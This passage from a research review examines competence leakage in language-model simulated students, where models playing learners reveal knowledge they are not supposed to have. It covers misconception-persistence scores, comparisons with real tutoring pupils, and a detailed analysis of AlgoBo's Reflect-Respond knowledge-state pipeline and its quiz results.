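Restoring the conversation raised the rate by more than 26 points on subtraction and by 16 to 26 points on science. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, because newly written conversations with the same sequence of teacher's messages raised the rate by only 8 points on subtraction and 12 on science. Something particular to the original conversations seems to have encouraged the leak, plausibly the earlier leaks in them. The subtraction transcripts contained about five violations each on average, so a replay often shows the model that Raphael has already subtracted correctly. The science transcripts contained about two each, and the gap between replayed and new conversations was much smaller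 there.

Selection could also explain part of that gap, because the researchers chose histories that had ended in a leak, and a fresh conversation could go differently. GPT-5's changes to the teacher's lines may also have removed some of the pressure to leak. A cleaner test would keep the original conversation and correct only the child's earlier violations.

The science replays show how much a single transcript depends on chance. GPT-5.3-chat was rerun on the same profiles and conversations in which it had already broken the profile once, and it did so again in only 37.3% of attempts. One transcript therefore can't show whether a leak would happen nearly every time or only one time in three.

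The scoring was also noisy. Four language models judged each reply, and at least three agreed in 86% of cases. When the researchers checked about 200 of those replies, they agreed with the majority verdict 81% of the time. The judges also saw the original faulty reply and the human annotator's objection to it. They were told to judge the new reply independently, but what they saw may still have inclined them to find fault again. A gap of 25 points is probably real despite these problems, but a gap of 5 could be due to noise.

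The researchers ran the same cases on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5. Showing the model only the question produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations, and the more capable models generally broke the profile less often. When GPT-5.5 saw only the question, it broke the profile slightly less often with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, but it did so more often in all three versions that included a conversation. A model that reasons at length may work out the correct answer and then be more likely to include it in its reply, but the researchers did not examine the reasoning and compared only this one pair of settings.

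### Whether misconceptions yield only to relevant feedback

Raphael was supposed to keep his misconception whatever the teacher said, whereas a tutee has to give its misconception up, but only for a good reason. Do and colleagues used three kinds of feedback to test whether models behave like such a tutee. They gave each model a maths problem and a wrong answer, and told it that it was a student who believed the answer was correct. They then gave it a teacher's comment and asked what it now thought the answer was.

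Let F_T be the share of replies that switch to the correct answer after feedback on the student's actual misconception. F_M is the share after feedback on a different misconception, and F_G the share after a generic message that the answer is wrong and the student should try again. The selective flip score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A student who switched always and only after relevant feedback would score 1, and one who switched equally often after all three kinds of feedback would score 0. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems with the basic prompt.

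| Model | F_T | F_M | F_G | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on this collection or on a second one, a set of multiple-choice questions from the learning platform Eedi. Adding an instruction to consider whether the feedback fitted the student's own approach made little difference.

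Even the higher scores overstate how well the Llama models responded to the relevance of feedback. Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself in 73% of cases after the generic message, 89% after feedback on the wrong misconception and 91% after feedback on the right one. Detailed feedback added 16 points even when it addressed the wrong misconception, and addressing the right one added only two more.

In one example, a student asked to solve |x + 1| = −14 has answered 13. The relevant feedback mentions that an absolute value can never be negative, so the equation has no solution. The irrelevant feedback says only that the bars enclose the whole expression and that the student must not split it. After the irrelevant feedback, Qwen3-80B-Thinking has the student suddenly remember that an absolute value cannot be negative and conclude that there is no solution. The teacher had not mentioned this, so the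 correction must have come from the model.

The test puts the models at a disadvantage because the prompt gives them the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they have little basis for identifying which comment addresses that misconception. In a further test, each model first explained in one sentence why it had chosen the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, then abandoned it just as readily whatever the teacher said, so missing information does not fully explain their behavior. The experiment did not test a tutee whose prompt states the misconception outright, as AlgoBo's prompt states its difficulties.

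It is also unclear how real students would score, because Do and colleagues did not test any. Some students find their own mistake as soon as a teacher tells them the answer is wrong, especially if it was a slip, yet the score counts every such correction as a failure. A student who corrects 93% of systematic errors after a bare "try again" is implausible, but the realistic figure is unlikely to be zero.

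Do and colleagues then retrained two small models on sample replies in which the student gave up the misconception only after relevant feedback. On arithmetic, the score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.447 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the Eedi questions, where the misconceptions are harder to tell apart, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090. Both models also improved on whichever collection they had not been trained on. They still usually reached the correct answer after relevant feedback, so retraining had changed when they used their ability to solve the problems without removing it.

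### Simulated turns beside real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated students with real ones. The researchers used online conversations in which trained human tutors helped British pupils of middle-school age with maths questions on Eedi. At each turn, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the pupil's next message. The researchers then compared this message with the one the pupil had actually sent, using 382 conversations that were not used in training.

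When a real pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as a student made the same error only 2.2% of the time. Adding a description of the pupil's personality or a sample conversation raised this to about 3%. GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, reproduced 0.9% of the errors. GPT-4.1 reached 18.7% when it was given a summary of the very conversation it was simulating, including the kinds of error the pupil would make, which was an unfair advantage. Small Llama models trained on real conversations reproduced between 5% and 8%.

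Nobody could predict every mistake a pupil will make, so 100% is not the right benchmark for these figures. The direction of the errors is more informative. The prompted models consistently erred towards giving correct answers more often than the pupils did. The models trained on real conversations also gave too many correct answers, but their proportion was closer to the pupils'.

In one conversation, a pupil has to find the number that gives 1/6 when multiplied by 5/8. The pupil suggests using the inverse, the tutor asks what that would be, and the pupil proposes dividing 5/8 by 1/6, which is the wrong way round. GPT-4.1 hedged like a pupil, with an "um" or a "right?", but put the fractions in the right order under every prompt, including the one with the summary. GPT-5 mini went beyond the question and gave the final answer, 4/15. One of the four models trained on real conversations reproduced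 the pupil's error.

Most of this is not competence leakage in the strict sense. The short instruction left open whether the student already knew how to solve the problem, so a correct answer did not contradict it. The comparison shows what a model does by default when its profile leaves a question open, and every profile leaves many questions open. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of tutoring systems, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list competence leakage among five hazards of simulated students and argue that each makes the tutor look more effective than it is. Competence leakage has this effect because almost any teaching appears to work if the student would have found the answer anyway.

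Scarlatos and colleagues also tracked the results over the first 15 pairs of messages. After the opening exchange, most measures stayed about level, and the prompted models generally became more realistic as they saw more of the conversation. However, the model always continued from the real pupil's messages, so a correct answer it gave at turn 3 was gone from the context by turn 4 and could not cause later drift.

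### Which mechanisms the results favour

Most of the leakage in these studies happened without a long conversation. GPT-5.3-chat broke Raphael's profile in 61.7% of attempts with nothing before the question, and the models in Do and colleagues' experiment abandoned a misconception after one comment. These results favour the two causes that act from the first reply, the model's stored knowledge and its training towards correct answers. The retraining experiment suggests that knowledge alone does not determine whether a model leaks, because the two small models learned to hold back even though they could still solve the problems. It does not show that the original training caused the leakage, since Do and colleagues tested no base models.

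The tutor's messages mainly trigger corrections. A leading question that contains the answer can produce a correct reply, but most models also corrected themselves in more than 90% of cases after the generic message, which contained no mathematics. Advising tutors to avoid hints would therefore not be enough, because a tutor has to be able to tell the tutee that it is wrong, and that alone often makes an ordinary prompted model correct itself.

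The idea that one competent reply leads to another has weaker support. It would explain why replayed conversations caused more leaks than new ones, and why Scarlatos and colleagues saw no steady decline when they kept the model's own replies out of the context. Neither study was designed to test it, and both results have other possible explanations.

These studies provide the least evidence about the fading system prompt, because their conversations were too short to dilute it much. The subtraction transcripts averaged only about 640 words, counting both the teacher and the child, while Raphael's profile has more than 300. If every word received equal attention, the profile would still receive about a third of the total at the end. So the results are compatible with the steady fall in persona scores that Leins and colleagues measured over 28 turns, where more text may have diluted the prompt.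 But fading cannot explain the leaks that followed an isolated question. The model's input in those replays was little more than the profile and the question, so repeating the profile would probably not have helped.

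## How the reflect-then-respond pipeline works

The model that played Raphael had a detailed profile but still answered from its own knowledge. For the second version of AlgoBo, Jin and colleagues used a different design, which they call Reflect-Respond. The model selects entries from a written record of what AlgoBo knows and puts them into a student's words, so it no longer has to answer the tutor as an ignorant student would.

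### Three aims

Jin and colleagues wanted the new AlgoBo to have three properties. Reconfigurability is how precisely a designer can set what the tutee can answer. For example, if the designer gives AlgoBo the swapped pointer updates, it should make exactly that mistake. Persistence is how well the tutee's level stays the same when nobody has taught it anything relevant. AlgoBo should not correct its own misconceptions, and hearing a joke should not make it better at binary search. Adaptability is how well its level changes to match what the tutor teaches.

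Persistence and adaptability are each easy to achieve alone. A tutee could avoid drift by ignoring every message, or adapt by treating every message as a lesson, even a joke. To achieve both, the pipeline has to decide after each message whether the tutor has taught anything. In the notation used earlier, the Reflect step maintains A(t), what AlgoBo may legitimately show, and the Respond step tries to keep the reply within it.

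### The knowledge state

The record is a JSON object, which is structured text that both a program and a person can read. It contains two lists. The one called "facts" holds explanations in ordinary language, and the one called "code_implementation" holds pieces of code. A beginner who has heard how binary search works but can write only one line of it might start with this state:

```json
{
  "facts": [
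    "Binary search compares the target with the middle item of a sorted list."
  ],
  "code_implementation": [
    "mid = (low + high) // 2"
  ]
}
```

Here "low" and "high" are the two pointers, and the line of code finds the position halfway between them.

An instructor sets the knowledge level by editing the lists. If both are empty, AlgoBo should know nothing about the topic. If they contain facts but no code, it should be able to describe the algorithm but not write it. To give AlgoBo a misconception, the instructor enters a false statement or faulty code like any other item. The record doesn't mark the item as wrong, whereas Raphael's profile labeled his errors.

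The knowledge state also makes ignorance the default for anything the designer did not think of. The first AlgoBo could mention the algorithm's running time because its prompt did not rule it out. With a knowledge state, the running time counts as unknown unless an entry contains it. The designer no longer has to list everything AlgoBo doesn't know, a list that would be endless for any real subject.

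Two flat lists are a simple way to represent a student's knowledge. Jin and colleagues suggest that other versions could arrange the knowledge as a tree, or give the record a fixed size and drop whatever the tutee used least recently, which would crudely simulate forgetting.

### Four calls to the model

On a typical turn, the program calls GPT-4 four times, with a different prompt each time. The Extract and Update calls make up the Reflect step, and the Retrieve and Compose calls make up the Respond step. Each prompt has a short instruction followed by worked examples, which show the model the pattern to follow without changing its weights.

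| Call | Input | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | The last three messages | Pick out important information and code | A sentence, code or both, or "NONE" if there is nothing useful |
| Update | The knowledge state and the extracted item | Merge the item with a related entry, add it if it is new, or change nothing if it is already there; keep the result as short as possible | The complete revised state |
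| Retrieve | The recent conversation and the knowledge state | Find the entries directly relevant to answering the tutor | The positions of at most three entries |
| Compose | The recent conversation and the retrieved entries | Paraphrase the entries to fit the conversation, concisely and clearly | The tutee's reply |

Extract needs more than the tutor's latest message because a correction is often unclear without the thing it corrects. In one worked example, the tutee has written a loop that starts at position 1 of a list, and the tutor says it should start at 0. The example's output is that rule and a corrected copy of the tutee's loop. If the tutor and tutee take turns, each tutor message appears in the three-message window twice, once when it arrives and once on the next turn. Extract cannot detect the repetition because its input does not include the knowledge state.

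When an item repeats what is already in the record, Update leaves the record unchanged. It also has to limit a correction to what the tutor corrected. In one worked example, the record contains two mistakes about linear search, which checks the items of a list one after another. The first is the claim that linear search divides each element into three parts, and the second is a "while" loop used for a check that needs an "if". The new item explains the "if". Update therefore replaces the "while" with an "if" in both the facts and the code, but leaves the mistake about three parts because the new item doesn't address it. Do and colleagues found that ordinary prompted models lacked this selectivity.

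Jin and colleagues' project page shows a simpler case, with the record beside a short conversation. At first, the record contains only the fact that binary search is a search algorithm. It stays the same when the tutor asks how much AlgoBo knows, and gains a second fact when the tutor explains that the algorithm keeps halving the space it searches.

Retrieve returns the positions of entries in the record instead of their text. In one worked example, the tutor asks how to implement merge sort, and the record holds four facts and two lines of code. The correct output is position 0 in each list, meaning the first fact and the first line of code. Because the model outputs only positions at this step, it can choose the wrong entries but cannot add anything to them. The limit of three also prevents AlgoBo from reciting its whole record in a single reply once it has been taught a lot.

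Only the Compose call writes text for the tutor to read. One of its worked examples starts from two false claims, that merge sort uses dynamic programming and that it takes time proportional to the fourth power of the list's length. The tutee's reply cheerfully repeats both, which shows the model that it should reword a false entry rather than correct it. In another example, the statement is the first line of a loop and the words "I'm not sure", and the reply is that line followed by a comment that the tutee does not know what comes next. AlgoBo can therefore offer part of a program without finishing it.

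If Retrieve finds nothing relevant, AlgoBo gives a fixed reply: "I'm not sure how to do that. Could you explain it to me?" *EducaSim* (2026), a simulated class in which instructors practise teaching introductory programming, applies a similar rule. Its agents answer correctly if they have the knowledge a question requires and incorrectly if they don't. AlgoBo's request for an explanation is better suited to learning by teaching, because it gives the tutor something to explain.

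The whole loop is short:

```text
state = starting facts and code

for each message from the tutor:
    recent = the last three messages

    # Reflect
    item = Extract(recent)
    if item is not "NONE":
        state = Update(state, item)

    # Respond
    positions = Retrieve(recent, state)
    if positions is empty:
        reply = the fixed request for an explanation
    else:
        statement = the entries at those positions
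        if one of the two lists supplied no entry:
            add "I'm not sure" to statement
        reply = Compose(recent, statement)

    send reply
```

Jin and colleagues leave out two details needed to rebuild the pipeline. They specify a three-message window for the Reflect step but not for the Respond step. The pseudocode assumes the same window for both because no published example is longer than three messages. They also do not explain where the words "I'm not sure" in the Compose examples come from. The rule above fits both published examples, in which the statement contains either facts or code but not both.

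### Two turns of a lesson

The following lesson is an invented example. It starts from the knowledge state shown earlier, which contains one fact and one line of code. AlgoBo has just asked how to move the pointers.

In the first turn, the tutor supplies a missing rule. If the middle item is smaller than the target, "low" moves to the position after the middle, because every earlier item is too small as well. Extract returns this rule as a sentence. The record has no entry about moving the pointers, so Update adds one:

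```json
{
  "facts": [
    "Binary search compares the target with the middle item of a sorted list.",
    "If the middle item is smaller than the target, low moves to the position after the middle, because every earlier item is too small as well."
  ],
  "code_implementation": [
    "mid = (low + high) // 2"
  ]
}
```

Retrieve then returns position 1 in the list of facts, the new rule, and nothing from the list of code. The program looks up the rule and adds "I'm not sure". Compose turns this into a reply in which AlgoBo repeats when and why "low" moves and says it doesn't know how to write the step in code.

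An expert would see that "high" has to move in the opposite case, when the middle item is too large. AlgoBo should not mention this, because no entry contains it. Under the pipeline's rules, AlgoBo may only paraphrase the record, even if a bright beginner might have inferred more from what the tutor said.

In the second turn, the tutor asks how many comparisons a list of 1,000 items could need. The three messages in the window are the tutor's rule about "low", AlgoBo's reply and this question. Extract returns the rule again because it is the only information in the window. The rule is already recorded, so Update leaves the state unchanged. No entry concerns the number of comparisons, so Retrieve returns two empty lists and AlgoBo gives its fixed reply. GPT-4 could have worked out that the answer is at most ten, but it was not prompted to do so in any of the calls.

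### Why the record changes before the reply

If the program wrote AlgoBo's reply before revising the record, the reply would always draw on a record that was one message out of date. In the first turn above, Retrieve would have searched a record with no rule about the pointers, and AlgoBo could have asked for an explanation that the tutor had just given. A designer could avoid this by telling the model to answer from the tutor's latest message as well as from the record, but the model would then have to compose the reply and judge what AlgoBo had learned at the same time, as it did in the first AlgoBo.

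Because the record is written before the reply, a researcher can also compare the reply with the entries that were supposed to produce it. If AlgoBo explains how to move "high" and no entry covers it, the Respond step has leaked knowledge. If an entry covers it but the tutor never taught it, the fault is in the starting state or the Reflect step. A record written after the reply might just describe whatever the reply revealed, including a leak.

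Yuan and colleagues recommend this kind of design because, they write, simulated students based only on prompts often jump abruptly from novice to expert, and their competence is unstable from turn to turn. They want designers to pair the model with an explicit learner state and a defined rule for changing it, so that designers can trace a failure to the state, the rule or the connection between the state and the model. In AlgoBo, a language model applies the rule, which makes it less exact than an equation for updating a proficiency score.

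In AlgoBo's pipeline, reflecting means updating a store with what the tutee has learned from the conversation. Elsewhere, the word often refers to a model reviewing and improving its own answer. *Agent4Edu* (2025), a system that simulates learners to generate exercise data, uses it in roughly this sense. The simulated learner has to name the concept that an exercise tests, and if it names the wrong one, a "corrective reflection" guides it to the right one. If a tutee checked its own answers, it would draw on the model's full knowledge and tend to remove the misconception that the tutor is supposed to find.

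### What each part is meant to prevent

Jin and colleagues designed the pipeline to counter the model's stored knowledge and its tendency to correct itself, both of which had caused problems in the first AlgoBo. The design is also relevant to the other proposed causes of drift, although they did not test its effect on each cause separately.

The pipeline tries to make the model's stored knowledge unnecessary rather than removing it. The Compose step doesn't have to solve the tutor's problem because it is given the content of the reply to reword. The fixed reply reduces the need for that knowledge further, because the model doesn't write any of it.

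Compose may reduce the conflict with training that favours correct answers through a similar change of task. Instead of having to answer a question about binary search incorrectly, as under an ordinary tutee prompt, the model has to accurately paraphrase a statement that happens to be wrong. A model that follows instructions well should keep the error, so the same training that works against the role in an ordinary prompt could support it here. The model can still recognise the mistake and correct it without saying so.

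The Reflect step should preserve a misconception when a cue contains no information. If a tutor says only that an answer is wrong, Extract has nothing to pick out, so the record and the misconception should both stay the same. In Do and colleagues' experiment, such a message was usually enough to make an ordinary prompted model correct itself. A leading question that states a rule is different, because the Reflect step can add the rule to the record.

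Fading matters less when every call starts afresh. Suppose the instruction and examples for one call take up 800 tokens, the record 200 and the three messages another 200. If every token received equal attention, the instruction and examples would get two-thirds of it, whether the call came in the fourth turn or the fortieth. They would still get 57% if the record doubled. In an ordinary conversation, the system prompt's share would keep shrinking. The record grows as the tutee learns, which is one reason to tell the model to keep it short.

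The short window also limits the influence of AlgoBo's own earlier replies. If the two sides take turns, each reply stays in the window for only one of AlgoBo's later turns. A slip in its third reply is therefore gone from the window by its fifth, but if the Reflect step has copied the slip into AlgoBo's recorded knowledge, it stays there.

These safeguards all act before or while the reply is written, and no later call checks the finished reply against the record. Yuan and colleagues describe such a check in MATHVC, a simulated maths classroom. If a character refers to a variable missing from its own flawed version of the problem, a controller blocks the reply or has the model rewrite it. AlgoBo's designers could add a fifth call to do this, but each reply already took about 30 seconds with the GPT-4 of the time. Another call would lengthen the wait because the calls have to run in sequence,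 with each one after the first depending on an earlier result.

### Questions every third message

A tutee that admits ignorance and repeats what it has learned may still do little to help its tutor learn. In the first trial, AlgoBo often asked for help but never asked a question that took the tutor beyond the learning material. Jin and colleagues therefore added a separate component called Mode-shifting. AlgoBo normally acts as a help-receiver, which learns from the tutor, but on every third message it becomes a questioner and asks "why" or "how". The researchers chose this interval because, in pilot studies, it drew out explanations without distracting tutors too much.

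The kind of question AlgoBo asks depends on how far the lesson has got. While the tutor is explaining the concept or helping with the code, AlgoBo asks for the reasons behind an instruction, such as why a loop uses "for" when "while" might also work. Once the program is finished, it asks how the lesson connects to a related algorithm or a real-life case. GPT-4 writes these questions from the conversation and the concept's name, but is not given the knowledge state, so they can mention things AlgoBo has never been taught. In one example for a lesson on linear search, the tutee asks whether hashing, a way of finding an item almost directly, would be faster.

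AlgoBo then keeps asking until the tutor gives a thorough answer with a valid example. In a sample conversation on the project page, the tutor says that "min" or "max" should change inside the loop, and AlgoBo asks why. The tutor answers that the search space has to shrink, which is true but brief, so AlgoBo asks for more detail. When an answer is good enough, AlgoBo summarises it and goes back to receiving help.

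A trained classifier judges the quality of each answer, and the result determines the next follow-up question. The follow-ups come from a protocol that Tasmia Shahriar and Noboru Matsuda developed for an earlier teachable agent, and GPT-4 only rewords them to fit the conversation. For example, if a tutor has described the list as sorted and later says that sorting isn't necessary, GPT-4 turns a stock remark about an inconsistency into a question about the sorted list. Jin and colleagues trained the classifier on dialogues from their first trial, so a developer rebuilding this part would need annotated conversations as well as prompts.

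Mode-shifting is meant to make the tutor explain more. It does not control what AlgoBo knows, and a tutee could have either mode-shifting or a knowledge state without the other. If tutors give better explanations to an AlgoBo with both components than to the first version, the improvement may come from the questions rather than the limited knowledge.

### What it costs to build, and why not change the weights

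Jin and colleagues wrote 19 worked examples, 290 lines in all, for the four calls, and another 16 examples of 210 lines for Mode-shifting. They used the same examples for binary search, merge sort and breadth-first search, and changed only the knowledge state. SimStudent, by comparison, needed more than a thousand lines of Java for simple equations. This comparison slightly overstates the pipeline's advantage, because a line of example text does much less than a line of Java. The examples can be brief only because GPT-4 already understands programming, and that same understanding leaks into the simulated learner's answers. It's also unclear how far the reduction in writing effort extends beyond algorithms, since Jin and colleagues tuned their prompts for programming and had yet to try other subjects such as maths and physics.

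*TeachTune* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the same general design to simulate students' traits as well as their knowledge, so that teachers can test a tutoring chatbot on them. The teacher adds or removes pieces of knowledge and sets traits such as motivation and academic stress on a five-point scale. A model turns these settings into a written overview of the student, which guides the student's replies. A weak answer can come from low motivation as well as from a gap in knowledge, so the student's competence is harder to judge from its replies than AlgoBo's is.

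A more direct way to limit a tutee would be to change the model itself, by editing its internal layers or retraining it so that it loses particular knowledge, as Song and colleagues did with Python. The first AlgoBo paper gives two reasons for preferring a store. First, retraining a model for every new combination of knowledge and misconceptions is expensive, whereas any number of tutees can share one model if each has its own small JSON file. Second, people can read and edit the file, so a teacher can check what AlgoBo is supposed to believe and correct a single entry, which nobody can do by looking at a model's weights.

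A store also suits a tutee that must learn during the conversation. Adding a rule about pointers takes two calls, Extract and Update, while a retrained model would have to relearn that rule and nothing else in the middle of a lesson. Retraining was also impractical because only OpenAI could edit GPT-4's weights.

These are good reasons to consider the store more convenient, but they don't show that it limits a tutee more effectively. A model that has lost a method cannot reveal it in any reply, whereas AlgoBo depends on four prompts to keep its model from using a method it still has. Jin and colleagues had difficulty finding the exact record that would make AlgoBo solve or fail a particular problem, because small changes in a prompt could alter what the model did. They suggest that future designs might need another layer of control between the record and the model.

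## Quiz tests: does the stored state decide what the tutee can answer?

If the reflect-then-respond pipeline works, editing AlgoBo's knowledge state should change what AlgoBo can answer. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving AlgoBo the same quiz with different knowledge states. They used GPT-4-0613, a model from June 2023, so the scores are better evidence about the design than about how a current model would perform.

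The quiz covered binary search, merge sort (which splits a list and merges the sorted parts) and breadth-first search (which explores a network outwards from a starting point). Each algorithm had nine multiple-choice questions, three each on understanding, implementation and analysis. For binary search, the understanding questions asked how the algorithm finds its target, what happens if the target is missing and how it handles a list with an even number of items. The implementation questions asked for missing pieces of code. The analysis questions asked about the worst-case running time, the effect of an unsorted list and which data structure is poorly suited to the algorithm.

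The researchers set the model's temperature to 0, which should make it give the same answer every time, but the answers still varied a little, so they ran each question five times and took the median. A question therefore counts as correct if AlgoBo got it right in at least three runs.

### Four starting records

For each algorithm, AlgoBo took the quiz with four starting records. One was empty, and another contained only facts, which for binary search meant a single sentence about repeatedly halving the list. The other two contained the facts plus code, which was correct in one record and wrong in the other. The wrong code for binary search had the two pointer updates swapped.

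Jin and colleagues report a score for each algorithm and question type. The sums below add those scores across the three algorithms and are not in their paper.

| Starting record | Understanding (of 9) | Implementation (of 9) | Analysis (of 9) | Total (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Facts and wrong code | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Facts and correct code | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 |

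A tutee that guessed among the four options for each question would average almost seven correct answers and score zero only about once in 2,400 quizzes. When its record is empty, AlgoBo has nothing to retrieve and gives a fixed reply that doesn't choose any option, so its score of zero doesn't show that GPT-4 can hold back an answer.

With facts but no code, AlgoBo got every implementation question wrong. Jin and colleagues conclude that keeping facts and code in separate lists helps a designer control each kind of knowledge. That seems right for code, but the separate lists did not keep code from affecting understanding. Adding code raised the understanding score from 3 to 8, even when the code was wrong. The list of facts is the same with and without code in the binary search records, the only ones the paper prints.

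Replacing correct code with wrong code made little difference. The total fell from 18 to 17, and the implementation score fell from 7 to 5. With the wrong binary search code in its record, AlgoBo still got all three implementation questions right. This contradicts Jin and colleagues' statement that AlgoBo followed its wrong code exactly and produced wrong code and answers. One of the three questions offers the swapped updates as an option, which a tutee that followed its record would have chosen. AlgoBo chose the correct option in at least three of the five runs.

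Merge sort fits their statement better, since AlgoBo got none of the three implementation questions right with wrong code. But it got only one right with correct code, so the wrong code can't explain most of those errors. The statement may also be true of programs AlgoBo wrote freely, without the correct version to refer to.

### Irrelevant talk, correct teaching and false teaching

To test persistence and adaptability, the researchers started AlgoBo with the facts-only record and gave it three statements from a tutor before the quiz. The irrelevant statements were about multiplying seven by seven, translating a French sentence, and telling fruit from vegetables.

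The correct lesson on binary search taught that the method is efficient when the list is sorted and the program can reach any position in constant time. It also gave the correct pointer updates and taught that the running time is logarithmic because each step halves the range. The false lesson taught that binary search uses hashing to go straight to a value, gave the swapped updates, and said the worst-case running time is the square of the list's length. The totals in the table are again sums of the published scores.

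| What AlgoBo heard before the quiz | Understanding (of 9) | Implementation (of 9) | Analysis (of 9) | Total (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Irrelevant statements | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| False lesson | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Correct lesson | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 |

Irrelevant talk left the total unchanged, although AlgoBo lost an understanding point on binary search and gained one on merge sort. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra entries in the record made the relevant ones stand out, so that AlgoBo retrieved knowledge it had missed before, but that should also have raised the total. In two further tests, the total was 7 and 8 after the same kind of talk, and the 7 rose to 9 after a second batch of irrelevant statements. Random variation explains these small changes at least as well as better retrieval does.

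AlgoBo's level therefore persisted through irrelevant talk, but this was an easy test. Nobody asked AlgoBo leading questions or told it that an answer was wrong. In Do and colleagues' experiment, just telling models that their answer was wrong was enough to make most of them correct themselves. Persistence also means keeping a misconception until someone corrects it. The quiz can't show whether AlgoBo would have done so, because none of these conversations started from the record with wrong code.

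AlgoBo adapted much more clearly to correct teaching. Its total score rose from 8 to 26, and its correct implementation answers rose from zero to nine. Further tests of the correct lesson gave totals of 25 and 26.

The false lesson also raised the score, to 14 in one test and 12 in another. Jin and colleagues attribute this to correct information within the false lesson. This is partly convincing, because the swapped code still moves each pointer one place past the middle, which is enough to fill one of the quiz's blanks. But AlgoBo probably got at least one answer from GPT-4's own knowledge or from the quiz options. Jin and colleagues report that the swapped code led AlgoBo to infer that the search returns a "not found" value when the target is missing, and that this solved an implementation question. The swapped code doesn't mention a missing target, and in the published quiz the inference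 is the answer to an understanding question.

### Lessons that contradict each other

The researchers also gave AlgoBo two conversations in a row, with a quiz after each. Every sequence started from a total of 8.

| First conversation | Total (of 27) | Second conversation | Total (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 7 | Irrelevant | 9 |
| Irrelevant | 8 | Correct lesson | 26 |
| False lesson | 12 | Correct lesson | 23 |
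| Correct lesson | 25 | False lesson | 25 |

A correct lesson nearly made up for an earlier false one, but when the false lesson came second, it did not lower the tutee's quiz score. A tutee that is supposed to believe its tutor should have lost at least a few points there, even though some real students would also resist a claim that contradicted what they had just learned.

Jin and colleagues give two possible reasons. The prompt for Update asks for a short record, so the model may have dropped conflicting entries. Language models may also be biased toward widespread claims, which are often true. Brevity could explain why one of two conflicting entries disappeared, but only the second reason could explain why it was the false one.

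Even then, deletion can't be the whole explanation. In the published log where the false lesson is followed by the correct one, the final record still contains the hashing claim and the swapped code, yet AlgoBo answered all nine binary search questions correctly. GPT-4 must have ignored those entries or chosen correct ones instead. This result and the small effect of wrong code in the starting record show that the pipeline had weak control over wrong beliefs. A confused tutor could teach AlgoBo something false and still get the right answer back, which could not happen with SimStudent.

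### How many answers the record can justify

AlgoBo could learn what the tutor taught and still reveal things that nobody had taught it, so a rising score after a correct lesson is not enough to show that it answered only from its record. One way to check is to count the questions that a student could answer from the record alone.

The table does this for binary search. Its limits are a judgement based on the published questions, not a result from Jin and colleagues, and they allow for some reasoning, such as working out the running time from repeated halving.

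| Record for binary search | Most answers it could justify (of 9) | AlgoBo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Facts only | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Facts and wrong code | 3 | 6 |
| Facts and correct code | 4 | 7 |
| Facts, then the false lesson | 2 | 5 |
| Facts, then the correct lesson | 6 | 9 |

With the wrong code in its record, AlgoBo answered all six understanding and implementation questions correctly, but the record supports only two of those answers. The sentence about halving describes how the algorithm finds its target, and the swapped code happens to contain the right expression for one blank, although under the wrong condition. The record doesn't cover a missing target, an even number of items or the condition that a recursive version should check first. On the remaining question, it contradicts the correct answer.

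The correct lesson doesn't cover those three topics either, but AlgoBo answered all three questions correctly after it. AlgoBo therefore adapted to correct teaching, but it improved more than it should have given what the lesson covered.

This is probably because Compose receives the recent conversation as well as the retrieved entries. Once Retrieve finds anything relevant, GPT-4 has the question and its options, and can answer using knowledge that isn't in the record. The record would then largely determine whether AlgoBo answers, while GPT-4's own knowledge would influence which option it picks. This would explain why even wrong code raised the understanding score, but testing the explanation would require the retrieved entries for each question.

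### Differences too small to trust

The facts-only record scored 5 in the comparison of starting records and 8 at the start of the conversation tests, although the record and the questions were supposed to be the same. In the second measurement, AlgoBo got one more question right on each algorithm. Jin and colleagues also report how often its answers differed between runs, and those figures are identical in both measurements for every algorithm and type of question. Both sets of scores may therefore come from the same runs, with an error in one of the tables. If they came from separate runs, taking the median of five did not prevent a three-point difference.

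Either way, a three-point gap is weak evidence. The one-point difference between wrong and correct code is weaker still, so we can't conclude from the quiz that wrong code reduced the total. The gain of 4 to 6 points after the false lesson is more likely to be real, though its size is uncertain. The 18-point gain after the correct lesson is far too large to dismiss as noise.

### What multiple-choice scores leave out

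Guessing makes it hard to convert a quiz score into an amount of knowledge. If a student knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4.

If a student guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 50% means that it knows about a third of the answers. Song and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test how much Python their retrained model had forgotten. The original model scored about 85%. When they used at least 40% of the available questions on the chosen topics to make the model forget, its score fell below 50%. The retrained model may therefore have known less than its score suggests. This correction for guessing doesn't work for AlgoBo, because AlgoBo can ask for an explanation instead of guessing.

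The options can also give the answer away. The question about a missing target has four options: an endless loop, the nearest value, a report that the target was not found, and a program error. Someone who had never heard of binary search could plausibly choose "not found", so AlgoBo's unjustified answers are not all competence leakage. To measure how much the options raise the score, researchers could give the same records and questions to people who don't know the algorithms, or ask AlgoBo the questions without options.

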